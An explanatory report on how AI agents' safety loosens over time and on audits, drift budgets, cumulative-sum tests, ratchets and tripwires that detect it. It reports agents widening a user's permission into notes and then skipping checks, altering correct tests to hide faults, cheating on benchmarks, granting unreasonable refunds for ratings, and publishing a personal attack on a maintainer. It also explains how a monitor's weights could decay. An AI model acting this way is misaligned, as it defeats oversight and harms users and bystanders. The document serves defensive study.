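Training a model on its own results tends to reduce its refusals of harmful requests over many steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-training. Their refusal rates for harmful requests started at 96 to 99 percent, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, and ended at about 70 to 75 percent. The paper predicts a further collapse with longer training, although the rates had levelled off. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero models every ten steps for 200 steps and also found a gradual decline in safety.

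As with bio-creep, small losses of this kind can pass every individual check. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that loses 1 percent of its safety compliance each generation would keep about 60 percent of it after 50 generations. This calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, but the models in the 500-step experiment declined quickly and then levelled off.

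Stored memories can change an agent's behaviour much more abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. In the logs, they found that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is a plausible cause of the change, although ten test requests give only a rough measure of its size.

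A single session can be enough to change when an agent asks for confirmation. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. A model graded 599 such notes and rated 93 percent of them as broader than the user's instruction. In one note, the agent instructed future sessions to "Just proceed" without asking for confirmation.

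Liang and colleagues then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, in which a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, the agents skipped the check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. Careful note-taking would not have prevented all the skipped checks, because agents given the original conversation instead of a note still skipped 10 to 60 percent of them.

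The change began with a user's instruction rather than a run of harmless departures, so this is not normalization of deviance in the strict sense. Another experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closer. Agents first repaired outdated software tests for correct code, so changing the tests was the right solution. They later faced correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. After ten repair sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed such a test in 82 percent of cases so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3 percent without memory. After one session, the figure was 54 percent.

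Across five models, 79 percent of the altered tests now treated the faulty result as the expected one. A security flaw no longer counted as a fault, as had happened with the cracks in NASA's turbine blades. The effect varies between models. On a separate benchmark whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18 to 19 percent.

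A jump after one session should be easy to detect by testing the agent before and after that session, but the test has to include high-stakes tasks. If the reviewer tried only more clean-up chores, the agent that had stopped asking would look more efficient and just as safe.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

All these experiments used artificial tasks, and some were designed to find failures. Das and colleagues paired each changing agent with a frozen copy, which makes it easier to trace a failure to something the agent had learned. But their software revised the test tasks to find ones that the frozen copy handled safely and the changed agent did not. This method can show that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

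A case from February 2026 shows why evidence from real use is scarce. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on the maintainer of a Python software library, who had rejected its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer describes the attack as an attempt to shame them into accepting the changes. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, had also deleted the machine it ran on. Dated copies of the agent's files could have shown whether its instructions had changed before the attack. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent drifted or behaved this way from the start.

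### The weights in Nautilus Compass

The monitor in *Nautilus Compass*, which reweights its samples of unwanted behaviour when users label its alerts, can loosen through experience as well. Each weight normally starts at 1, and the program updates it by this rule:

new weight = old weight × 0.7^f × 1.1^c

Here f is the number of false alarms and c is the number of correct alerts. The weight cannot fall below 0.05 or rise above 2.0.

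Suppose a share p of a sample's labelled alerts is correct. Over many alerts, the weight holds steady if the gains and losses cancel out:

p × ln(1.1) = (1 − p) × −ln(0.7)

0.0953 × p = 0.3567 × (1 − p)

p ≈ 0.79

A sample that is right less than about 79 percent of the time therefore loses weight in the long run. At 70 percent accuracy, its weight would typically fall from 1 to the floor after about 74 labelled alerts. Nine false alarms in a row would also take it from 1 to the floor, because 0.7^8 (0.058) is still above the floor and 0.7^9 (0.040) is below it. The sample would then need 32 correct alerts in a row to get back to 1. The same 79 percent standard applies to every sample, whether it describes untidy code or the deletion of a database.

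A sample can stop affecting the monitor's decisions long before its weight reaches the floor, because the monitor uses only three samples of each kind for a given prompt. It multiplies each unwanted sample's similarity to the prompt by the sample's weight, picks the three highest results and takes a weighted average of those samples' similarities. It does the same for samples of wanted behaviour, subtracts the unwanted average from the wanted one, and raises an alert if the result is below −0.032.

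Suppose a prompt has a similarity of 0.53 to a sample about deleting files and 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43 to three other unwanted samples. All weights are 1, and the average for wanted behaviour is 0.44. The top three unwanted samples average 0.473. Subtracting this from the wanted average gives −0.033, so the monitor raises an alert. If one false alarm has cut the first sample's weight to 0.7, its weighted similarity is 0.37 and it drops out of the top three. The unwanted average falls to 0.44, the difference is zero, and the monitor raises no alert.

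Two features limit this effect. A similarity of at least 0.538 to any one unwanted sample raises an alert, whatever that sample's weight. The score is also a weighted average, so it stays the same if all the weights shrink by the same proportion. A sample therefore loses influence only when its weight shrinks relative to the others.

When a user labels an alert a false alarm, the program changes its weights and also adds the prompt behind the alert to its samples of wanted behaviour. If a tired user gives this label to a real danger, the monitor will treat similar prompts as good signs. It also asks users first about alerts near the borderline, where mistakes are presumably most common. A sample could therefore fall short of 79 percent among the labelled alerts even if it does better overall.

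### What the evaluation gate checks

*Nautilus Compass* tests new weights and samples on 100 prompts before adopting them. Half the prompts are ordinary and half show unwanted behaviour. It calculates the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unwanted prompt looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It accepts an update if the AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as "marginal".

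The test prompts stay fixed, but it is unclear from the description whether the "original" samples used for comparison are the first set or the latest. If they are the latest and someone approves marginal updates by hand, losses could add up as they did in the medical software simulations, and ten updates could lower the AUC by up to 0.1.

The AUC can also stay the same when the effective threshold changes, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the published test, prompts showing unwanted behaviour typically scored around −0.05. If new samples of wanted behaviour raised every score by 0.02, the AUC would not change. But a typical prompt showing unwanted behaviour would now score around −0.03, just above the alert limit of −0.032, so it would not raise an alert.

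The developer had also used mistakes on these 100 prompts to write new samples, so the AUC of 0.92 on them is probably too high. The AUC was 0.83 on a separate frozen set taken from real coding sessions. The developer bars anyone from using that set to tune the samples, which makes it a better check on later versions, but the gate does not use it.

Nobody has reported that *Nautilus Compass* has loosened in this way. The decay follows from its formula, and the examples above use invented similarities. Its users so far are its developer and a small private group, and no long-term data exist on how they label alerts.

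### What a log has to record

*Nautilus Compass* logs each alert with the prompt and the sample that matched it. It also keeps a chained record of updates, in which later entries depend on earlier ones, so tampering leaves a trace. A reviewer could use these records to follow a sample's weight over time, but not to see what happened after prompts that raised no alert.

For an agent that uses tools, a log must connect each action to the rule that allowed it and to what happened afterwards. The entries below are invented:

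| What to record | Example | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Memory version 14: "Delete files without asking." | Which change allowed the action |
| Reason for the change | During a clean-up of one test folder, the user said, "No need to check with me." | Whether the new rule goes further than the instruction |
| Action and outcome | The agent deleted a customer folder without asking. Staff restored it two days later. | Whether the looser rule caused harm |

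The reason has to include the original instruction, since the agent's summary may already have widened it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that routine memory maintenance can change who a statement is attributed to and what the agent may use it for. If the agent trains on its own results, there is no note to read, so its operator also needs to keep the earlier model and the training data.

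The log has to record the commands that actually ran, because reading an agent's rules and statements is not enough to tell whether it acts safely. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often an agent acted unsafely. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models that refused a harmful request in words and then took steps towards carrying it out.

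The log also has to include actions the agent took without asking permission. Suppose an agent asks before 40 deletions in January and 10 in March. If it deleted 50 files each month, the share it asked about fell from four-fifths to one-fifth. If it deleted only 10 files in March, it asked about every deletion that month. These two cases would look the same in a log that contained only the requests.

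Outcome records should distinguish "checked and found harmless" from "no complaint received". Otherwise, a month without complaints could look like evidence that the agent no longer needs to ask. Some outcomes become known late, so staff must be able to add them to the original entry.

A good log also makes it possible to undo a change. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) calls for records of where memories came from, expiry dates for them, and a way to restore earlier versions. It describes removing bad memories without losing useful ones as an open problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents keep as little as possible by default and that people be able to review and revoke what the agents keep. Operators should also store a copy of the log off the agent's machine, so that a faulty agent or a deleted server cannot destroy it.

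## How fixed-reference audits, ratchets and tripwires work

A cumulative-drift audit compares a system's current state with a fixed reference, so it measures the total change however small each step was. Reviewers who compare each log entry only with the one before will miss slow loosening, even if the log is complete.

### Fifty-two steps of one percent

A company might use software that pays invoices and asks a person to approve any payment above €1,000. Because reviewers rarely find a problem, the software automatically raises this limit by 1 percent a week. A step test rejects any weekly change of more than 2 percent, so every increase passes. But the increases compound, and after 52 weeks the limit is 1.01^52, or about 1.68, times the original.

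| Week | Limit | Change since last week | Change since the start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | €1,010 | 1% | 1% |
| 9 | €1,094 | 1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | €1,105 | 1% | 10.5% |
| 26 | €1,295 | 1% | 29.5% |
| 52 | €1,678 | 1% | 67.8% |

A drift budget caps the total change. With a budget of 10 percent, the audit raises an alarm in week 10, when the limit is €1,105. A stricter step test would not replace the budget, because even if it rejected changes above 0.5 percent, the software could still raise the limit by 0.4 percent a week, or 23 percent in a year.

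Small changes can add up instead of roughly cancelling out. In 1988, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that several safety instruments at the Indian Point 2 reactor had drifted in the same direction between successive calibrations, and that the plant was not tracking the trend, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989). The plant calculated its safety margins with a formula for errors in random directions. By that formula, four errors of 1 percent combine to 2 percent (the square root of four), but four errors in the same direction add up to 4 percent. For the company's 52 weekly changes, the formula would give a total of about 7 percent, well within the budget.

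### The cumulative-sum test

A budget works well for a setting, because the software stores its exact value. Other quantities, such as the share of bad payments that get through, go up and down at random from week to week. The cumulative-sum test adds up small changes while discounting some of this noise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the change in week t, and k is an allowance that the test subtracts every week. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, and the test raises an alarm when S reaches the alarm level h. If x is 1 percent every week, k is 0.5 percent and h is 5 percent, S grows by 0.5 percentage points a week and triggers the alarm in week 10. If the software stopped raising the payment limit after week 9, S would shrink back to zero over the next nine weeks, but the drift budget would still show that the company had used 9.4 of its 10 percent.

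The choice of k depends on how fast a drift the company wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the change, or 0.5 for a change of 1. A cumulative-sum chart with this k detects that change sooner than any other with the same average time to a false alarm. The value of h sets how much evidence the test needs. The statistics software company SAS advises choosing k and h so that false alarms are rare and real changes are detected quickly.

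The table shows the trade-off if the weekly changes also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The times are averages calculated with a standard approximation.

| k | h | Time to a false alarm | Time to detect a drift of 1% a week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 5 | 940 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 | 3 | 120 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 0.25 | 5 | 140 weeks | 7 weeks |

The allowance also makes the test miss slow drift. If the payment limit rises by a steady 0.4 percent a week, the test subtracts more than it adds, so S never rises above zero. A self-updating baseline similarly misses changes below a certain rate. The 10 percent budget would catch this drift in week 24.

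The test can catch it too if x measures the distance from a fixed target instead of the weekly change. This is the usual form in industry, according to iTeh's *Control charts*, a catalogue entry for the international standard on the method. With €1,000 as the target, x would be 0.4 percent in the first week, 0.8 in the second and so on, and S would pass 5 in week 6. But a single harmless rise of 1 percent would also set off the alarm after ten weeks if nobody reversed it, so k has to be as large as the lasting change the company is willing to accept.

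### Checking what gets through

The effective threshold for payments can change even when the configured limit stays the same. To detect this, the company has to test which payments actually reach a person.

A fixed-reference audit can replay a stored set of known bad cases through the current system. Suppose the set contains 200 past fraudulent invoices, spread evenly between €1,000 and €2,000. At the start, the system would send all 200 to a person. It would pass 21 of them without review in week 10 and 136 in week 52. The invoices stay the same, so the difference must come from the system. A replay would also reveal the effect of a new scoring model, even if nobody had changed the cut-off.

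However, thieves may now use tricks that do not appear in the stored invoices. Engineers may also tune the system until it catches those 200 invoices and little else. The company can add recent frauds as a separate set, which keeps the old results comparable, and reserve another set that nobody uses for tuning.

A replay tests the software but not the people who act on its output. At U.S. Bank, the software could have passed a replay perfectly while investigators left almost all the wire-transfer alerts unread. Planting test cases in live traffic tests both. For example, a company could send itself a fake invoice with clear signs of fraud and see whether anyone stops it. Anthropic did something similar when it put a dangerous command into the permission prompts of hired testers.

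A planted invoice must be harmless if it is paid, for example because the money goes to the company's own account. It must also look like ordinary work, or staff will learn to spot the tests. Afterwards, engineers should remove it from the training data and any baseline so that the test does not change the system being tested.

Replays and planted cases contain only known dangers. To find others, the company can investigate a random sample of the payments that the software let through. If a share p of those payments is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a random sample of 300 contains no bad payments, the company can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the payments let through are bad.

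Among 20,000 unreviewed payments a month, a rate of 1 percent would still mean 200 bad ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to check 3,000 payments and find no bad ones. If they recognise only half of the bad payments they see, the upper limit on the rate doubles. The sample must also come from everything below the threshold, whereas U.S. Bank sampled only cases just under it. The rule of three applies to planted cases too. Staff who catch all 20 fake invoices might still miss up to about 14 percent in the long run.

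A clean sample also means less if it is one of many. If 1 percent of payments are bad, about one in 20 samples of 300 payments will contain no bad ones. A company that drew such a sample every week would get two or three clean ones a year and could present any of them as proof that few payments were bad.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Repeated looks also cause the opposite error, false alarms. An ordinary test's 5 percent false alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. Someone who looks every day and stops at the first alarming result will raise false alarms far more often. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated data in which nothing had changed. After each new observation, they recalculated a standard statistical bound designed to be wrong 10 percent of the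 time. Soon, the bound had been wrong at least once in more than 10 percent of runs.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains one kind as a series of bets. To check whether a system makes the wrong decision in more than 10 percent of cases, a tester starts with an imaginary €1. Each wrong decision multiplies the money by 2.8, and each right one by 0.8. If exactly 10 percent of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8), so the bets are fair.

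In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 5 percent, however long the game lasts and however often the player counts the money. An alarm set at €20 therefore has at most that chance of ever sounding falsely. If the true error rate is 30 percent, the player typically reaches €20 after about 20 cases. At 20 percent, it takes about 110. Practical versions adjust the stakes as evidence comes in.

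Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test of this general kind around a fixed reference. It works as follows:

1. **Measure the reference.** Before release, engineers measure the model's error rate on labelled cases and add a margin for chance. With 1,000 cases, the margin in one simulation was about 2.5 percentage points.
2. **Choose a tolerance.** They decide how much worse the model may get, for example 5 points.
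3. **Update a lower bound.** As true labels arrive, the test recalculates the lowest average error rate since release that fits the evidence.
4. **Raise an alarm.** It does so when this lower bound exceeds the reference, the margin and the tolerance together.

For a model with a measured error rate of 5 percent, the lower bound would have to pass 12.5 percent. The guarantee against false alarms holds even while conditions change, and harmless changes should not trigger the test. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images they had blurred, shifted or covered with zigzag lines. Only shifting the images consistently did enough harm to matter, although it arguably looked like the mildest change to a person.

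The test uses the average since release, so a long good record delays the alarm. If a model makes 5 percent errors for 100 weeks and 15 percent afterwards, its average takes another 100 weeks to reach 10 percent. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. With the test's error level set at 5 percent, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps apart on average.

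The test also needs true labels, which are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with labels from a second model. For example, the second model might flag 4 percent of 10,000 payments as mishandled by the system. On 200 payments that people also checked, the second model flagged 3 percent and the people flagged 6 percent. The method adds this 3-point gap to the 4 percent and estimates an error rate of 7 percent.

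The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, but a bad one makes real problems harder to detect. The payments that people check must also be a random sample, so the labels that a fraud filter happens to collect would be unsuitable. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that needs no true labels during monitoring. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model.

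A self-adjusting threshold already contains much of the evidence that a sequential test needs. Timans and colleagues point out that one popular adjustment method adds up the gaps between actual and permitted losses, as a simple sequential test could. The test stops when the total gets too large, whereas the adjustment method uses the total to move the threshold and continues running. The tracking rule that Atarmla analysed has the same form, so a limit on the total rise in its threshold could detect a permanent fault even after the alarm rate had returned to normal.

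*WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes, raises an alarm for severe ones and looks for the cause. Its users would still be wise to limit the total adaptation, since a severe change could occur as a series of mild ones.

### Who may loosen a limit

An audit or a test only reports drift. Ratchets and tripwires determine what happens next, and American nuclear plants have long used something close to both. Their instruments shut a reactor down when a measurement such as pressure passes a setpoint. The instruments drift with age, so technicians test them at regular intervals. A draft by TSTF, an industry task force on the plants' operating rules, sets out the procedure:

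1. Technicians measure the value at which the instrument really trips.
2. They compare it with the expected value. A large deviation in either direction requires an evaluation before the instrument returns to service.
3. They reset the instrument to the fixed setpoint, within a small tolerance, or to a safer value.
4. If they cannot do so, they declare the instrument inoperable and take the action that the plant's licence requires.

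For example, a reactor instrument might have a setpoint of 100, an expected drift of up to 2 units and an outer limit of 106. If it trips at 105, it would still have protected the reactor, but it has drifted more than twice as far as it should and may be faulty. A check against the outer limit alone would have passed it. Technicians move the instrument back to 100, whereas software that relearns its baseline might reset that baseline to 105.

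The plant may choose a safer setpoint, but if the licence lists the value, the NRC must review any change first. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the NRC approves a calculation method and the plant can then revise setpoints without amending its licence.

Before these rules, the NRC reports, plants had made too little allowance for drift and may have operated outside their permitted limits as a result. At the Oyster Creek plant, technicians could leave instruments at the upper edge of their calibration range, where a little more drift could carry them past the legal limit unnoticed. A company that lets its software settle at 9.9 percent against a budget of 10 percent runs a similar risk.

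For the payment software, a ratchet would let the program lower the €1,000 limit by itself but not raise it. Only an outsider could approve an increase, preferably someone whose workload would not shrink as a result. But if the software can never undo its own reductions, such as a cut to €950 during a wave of fraud, every scare will make it permanently stricter, and overworked staff will want to remove the safeguard. The approver can prevent this by agreeing in advance that automatic reductions expire and the limit then returns to €1,000, but no higher.

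Tightening a threshold can also cause harm. The fraud models that Pombal and colleagues retrained blocked more and more honest applicants, and a ratchet would have made that harder to reverse. The company therefore needs to count false alarms as well as missed cases.

A tripwire needs to trigger a safe action. Shutting down makes sense for a reactor, but switching off the approval check would let every payment through. When the payment limit reaches the 10 percent budget in week 10, the tripwire should return it to €1,000, stop further increases and notify a named person.

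The software must not be able to edit the reference, the budget or the running total. An agent with access to the settings file could change the budget from 10 to 20 percent. The running total could also be lost by accident. If the program keeps S only in working memory and someone restarts it every nine weeks, S will never rise above 4.5 and the alarm at 5 will never sound. A separate system should hold these values and record every attempt to change them.

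### Failures and remedies

References become outdated. After years of inflation, many more routine invoices exceed a €1,000 limit, and staff waste time checking them. The company can set a date for reviewing the reference, then run the old and new versions side by side for a while and keep both. It can also add a limit that does not depend on an earlier version. For instance, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can raise an alarm whenever accuracy falls below 80 percent, whatever it was before.

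Changes in the world can also set off an audit when the system is working properly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) addresses this for models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the model's totals are wrong even if it still picks out the right borrowers. Xu takes the month's total as given and looks only at which loans make it up. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers repay early, a good model should have given those 300 relatively high scores.

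Xu applied this to records from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, using one model replaced each January and another frozen in 2015. During monitoring from 2016 to 2025, the check on totals raised alarms for both models, starting in January 2018. The main test for a weaker link between scores and outcomes stayed below its alarm level for both. A separate test for any change in that link found a decline in the frozen model in April 2018. An alarm about totals calls for correcting the overall level, and one about the link calls for reviewing the model itself.

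The distinction also helps in reading ordinary dashboards. By a rough estimate, chance and changes in the mix and number of loans could account for about 70 percent of the monthly variation in AUC over that period for the model retrained yearly.

Repeated resetting can turn a budget back into a step test. If a manager approves the new payment limit each time the 10 percent alarm sounds, and makes it the new reference, the alarm will sound in weeks 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The limit will still be 68 percent looser at the end of the year, and the manager will have approved the increases five times, much as Mulloy signed six launch waivers. A second budget of 25 percent, measured from the original €1,000 and controlled by someone more senior, would prevent this by raising an alarm in week 23.

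The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises manufacturers to compare the device, after each software change, with the version in its most recent clearance. If the cumulative effect of the changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k), the application to sell a device as substantially equivalent to an existing one. The application should also describe certain smaller changes made since the last clearance. The guidance sets a drift budget without a numerical limit, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the changes exceed it. As with change control plans, a new clearance moves the reference, though only after an FDA review.

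Loosening can also spread across many settings. The amount of money that can leave the company without review depends on the payment limit, the number of unreviewed payments allowed per supplier and the number of trusted suppliers. If each rises by 9 percent, none exceeds its 10 percent budget, but the amount rises by about 30 percent (1.09³). The FDA recommends assessing simultaneous changes both separately and together. Replaying known bad cases measures the combined effect directly.

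Testing every setting separately also produces more false alarms, just as repeated proposals led to more bad approvals of medical software. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each candidate threshold over time, but does not hold if a company keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

Finally, people can ignore an alarm or switch it off, as U.S. Bank did when it ended its below-threshold tests. A better statistical test would not have helped, since the bank already knew the results. Sending results to someone outside the team that has to handle the extra work helps, as does treating a missed or cancelled test as an alarm. If nobody responds by a deadline, the system should automatically return to the last approved setting, so that the limit loosens only when someone decides to loosen it.

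### What has a record in practice

The tools differ widely in how much real use stands behind them:

| Tool | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Cumulative-sum charts | Established in industrial quality control, with an international standard |
| Resetting instruments to a fixed setpoint | Regular practice at American nuclear plants, with documented lapses |
| Comparing medical software with the last cleared version | FDA recommendation since 2017 |
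| Sampling below the threshold | U.S. Bank found many missed cases, then stopped |
| Replaying stored cases | Anthropic and the developer of *Nautilus Compass* use it to compare versions |
| Planted cases | Anthropic's experiment with hired testers |
| Sequential tests of deployed models | Simulations, benchmark data and Xu's replay of mortgage records |
| Drift budget, ratchet and tripwire together, for software that adjusts its own threshold | Proposal only |

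In April 2026, Solozobov noted that nobody had yet used sequential tests to check whether a company still has enough evidence to oversee a risk model. It also appears that nobody has published a live trial of the full combination in the last row.

The reactor procedure comes closest, but engineers can calculate a reactor's setpoint from a safety analysis, and the right value seldom changes. Most software lacks that advantage. The right limit for a fraud filter or a coding agent depends on what thieves, customers and programmers do, so the person who receives the alarm will more often have good reason to approve a looser limit.
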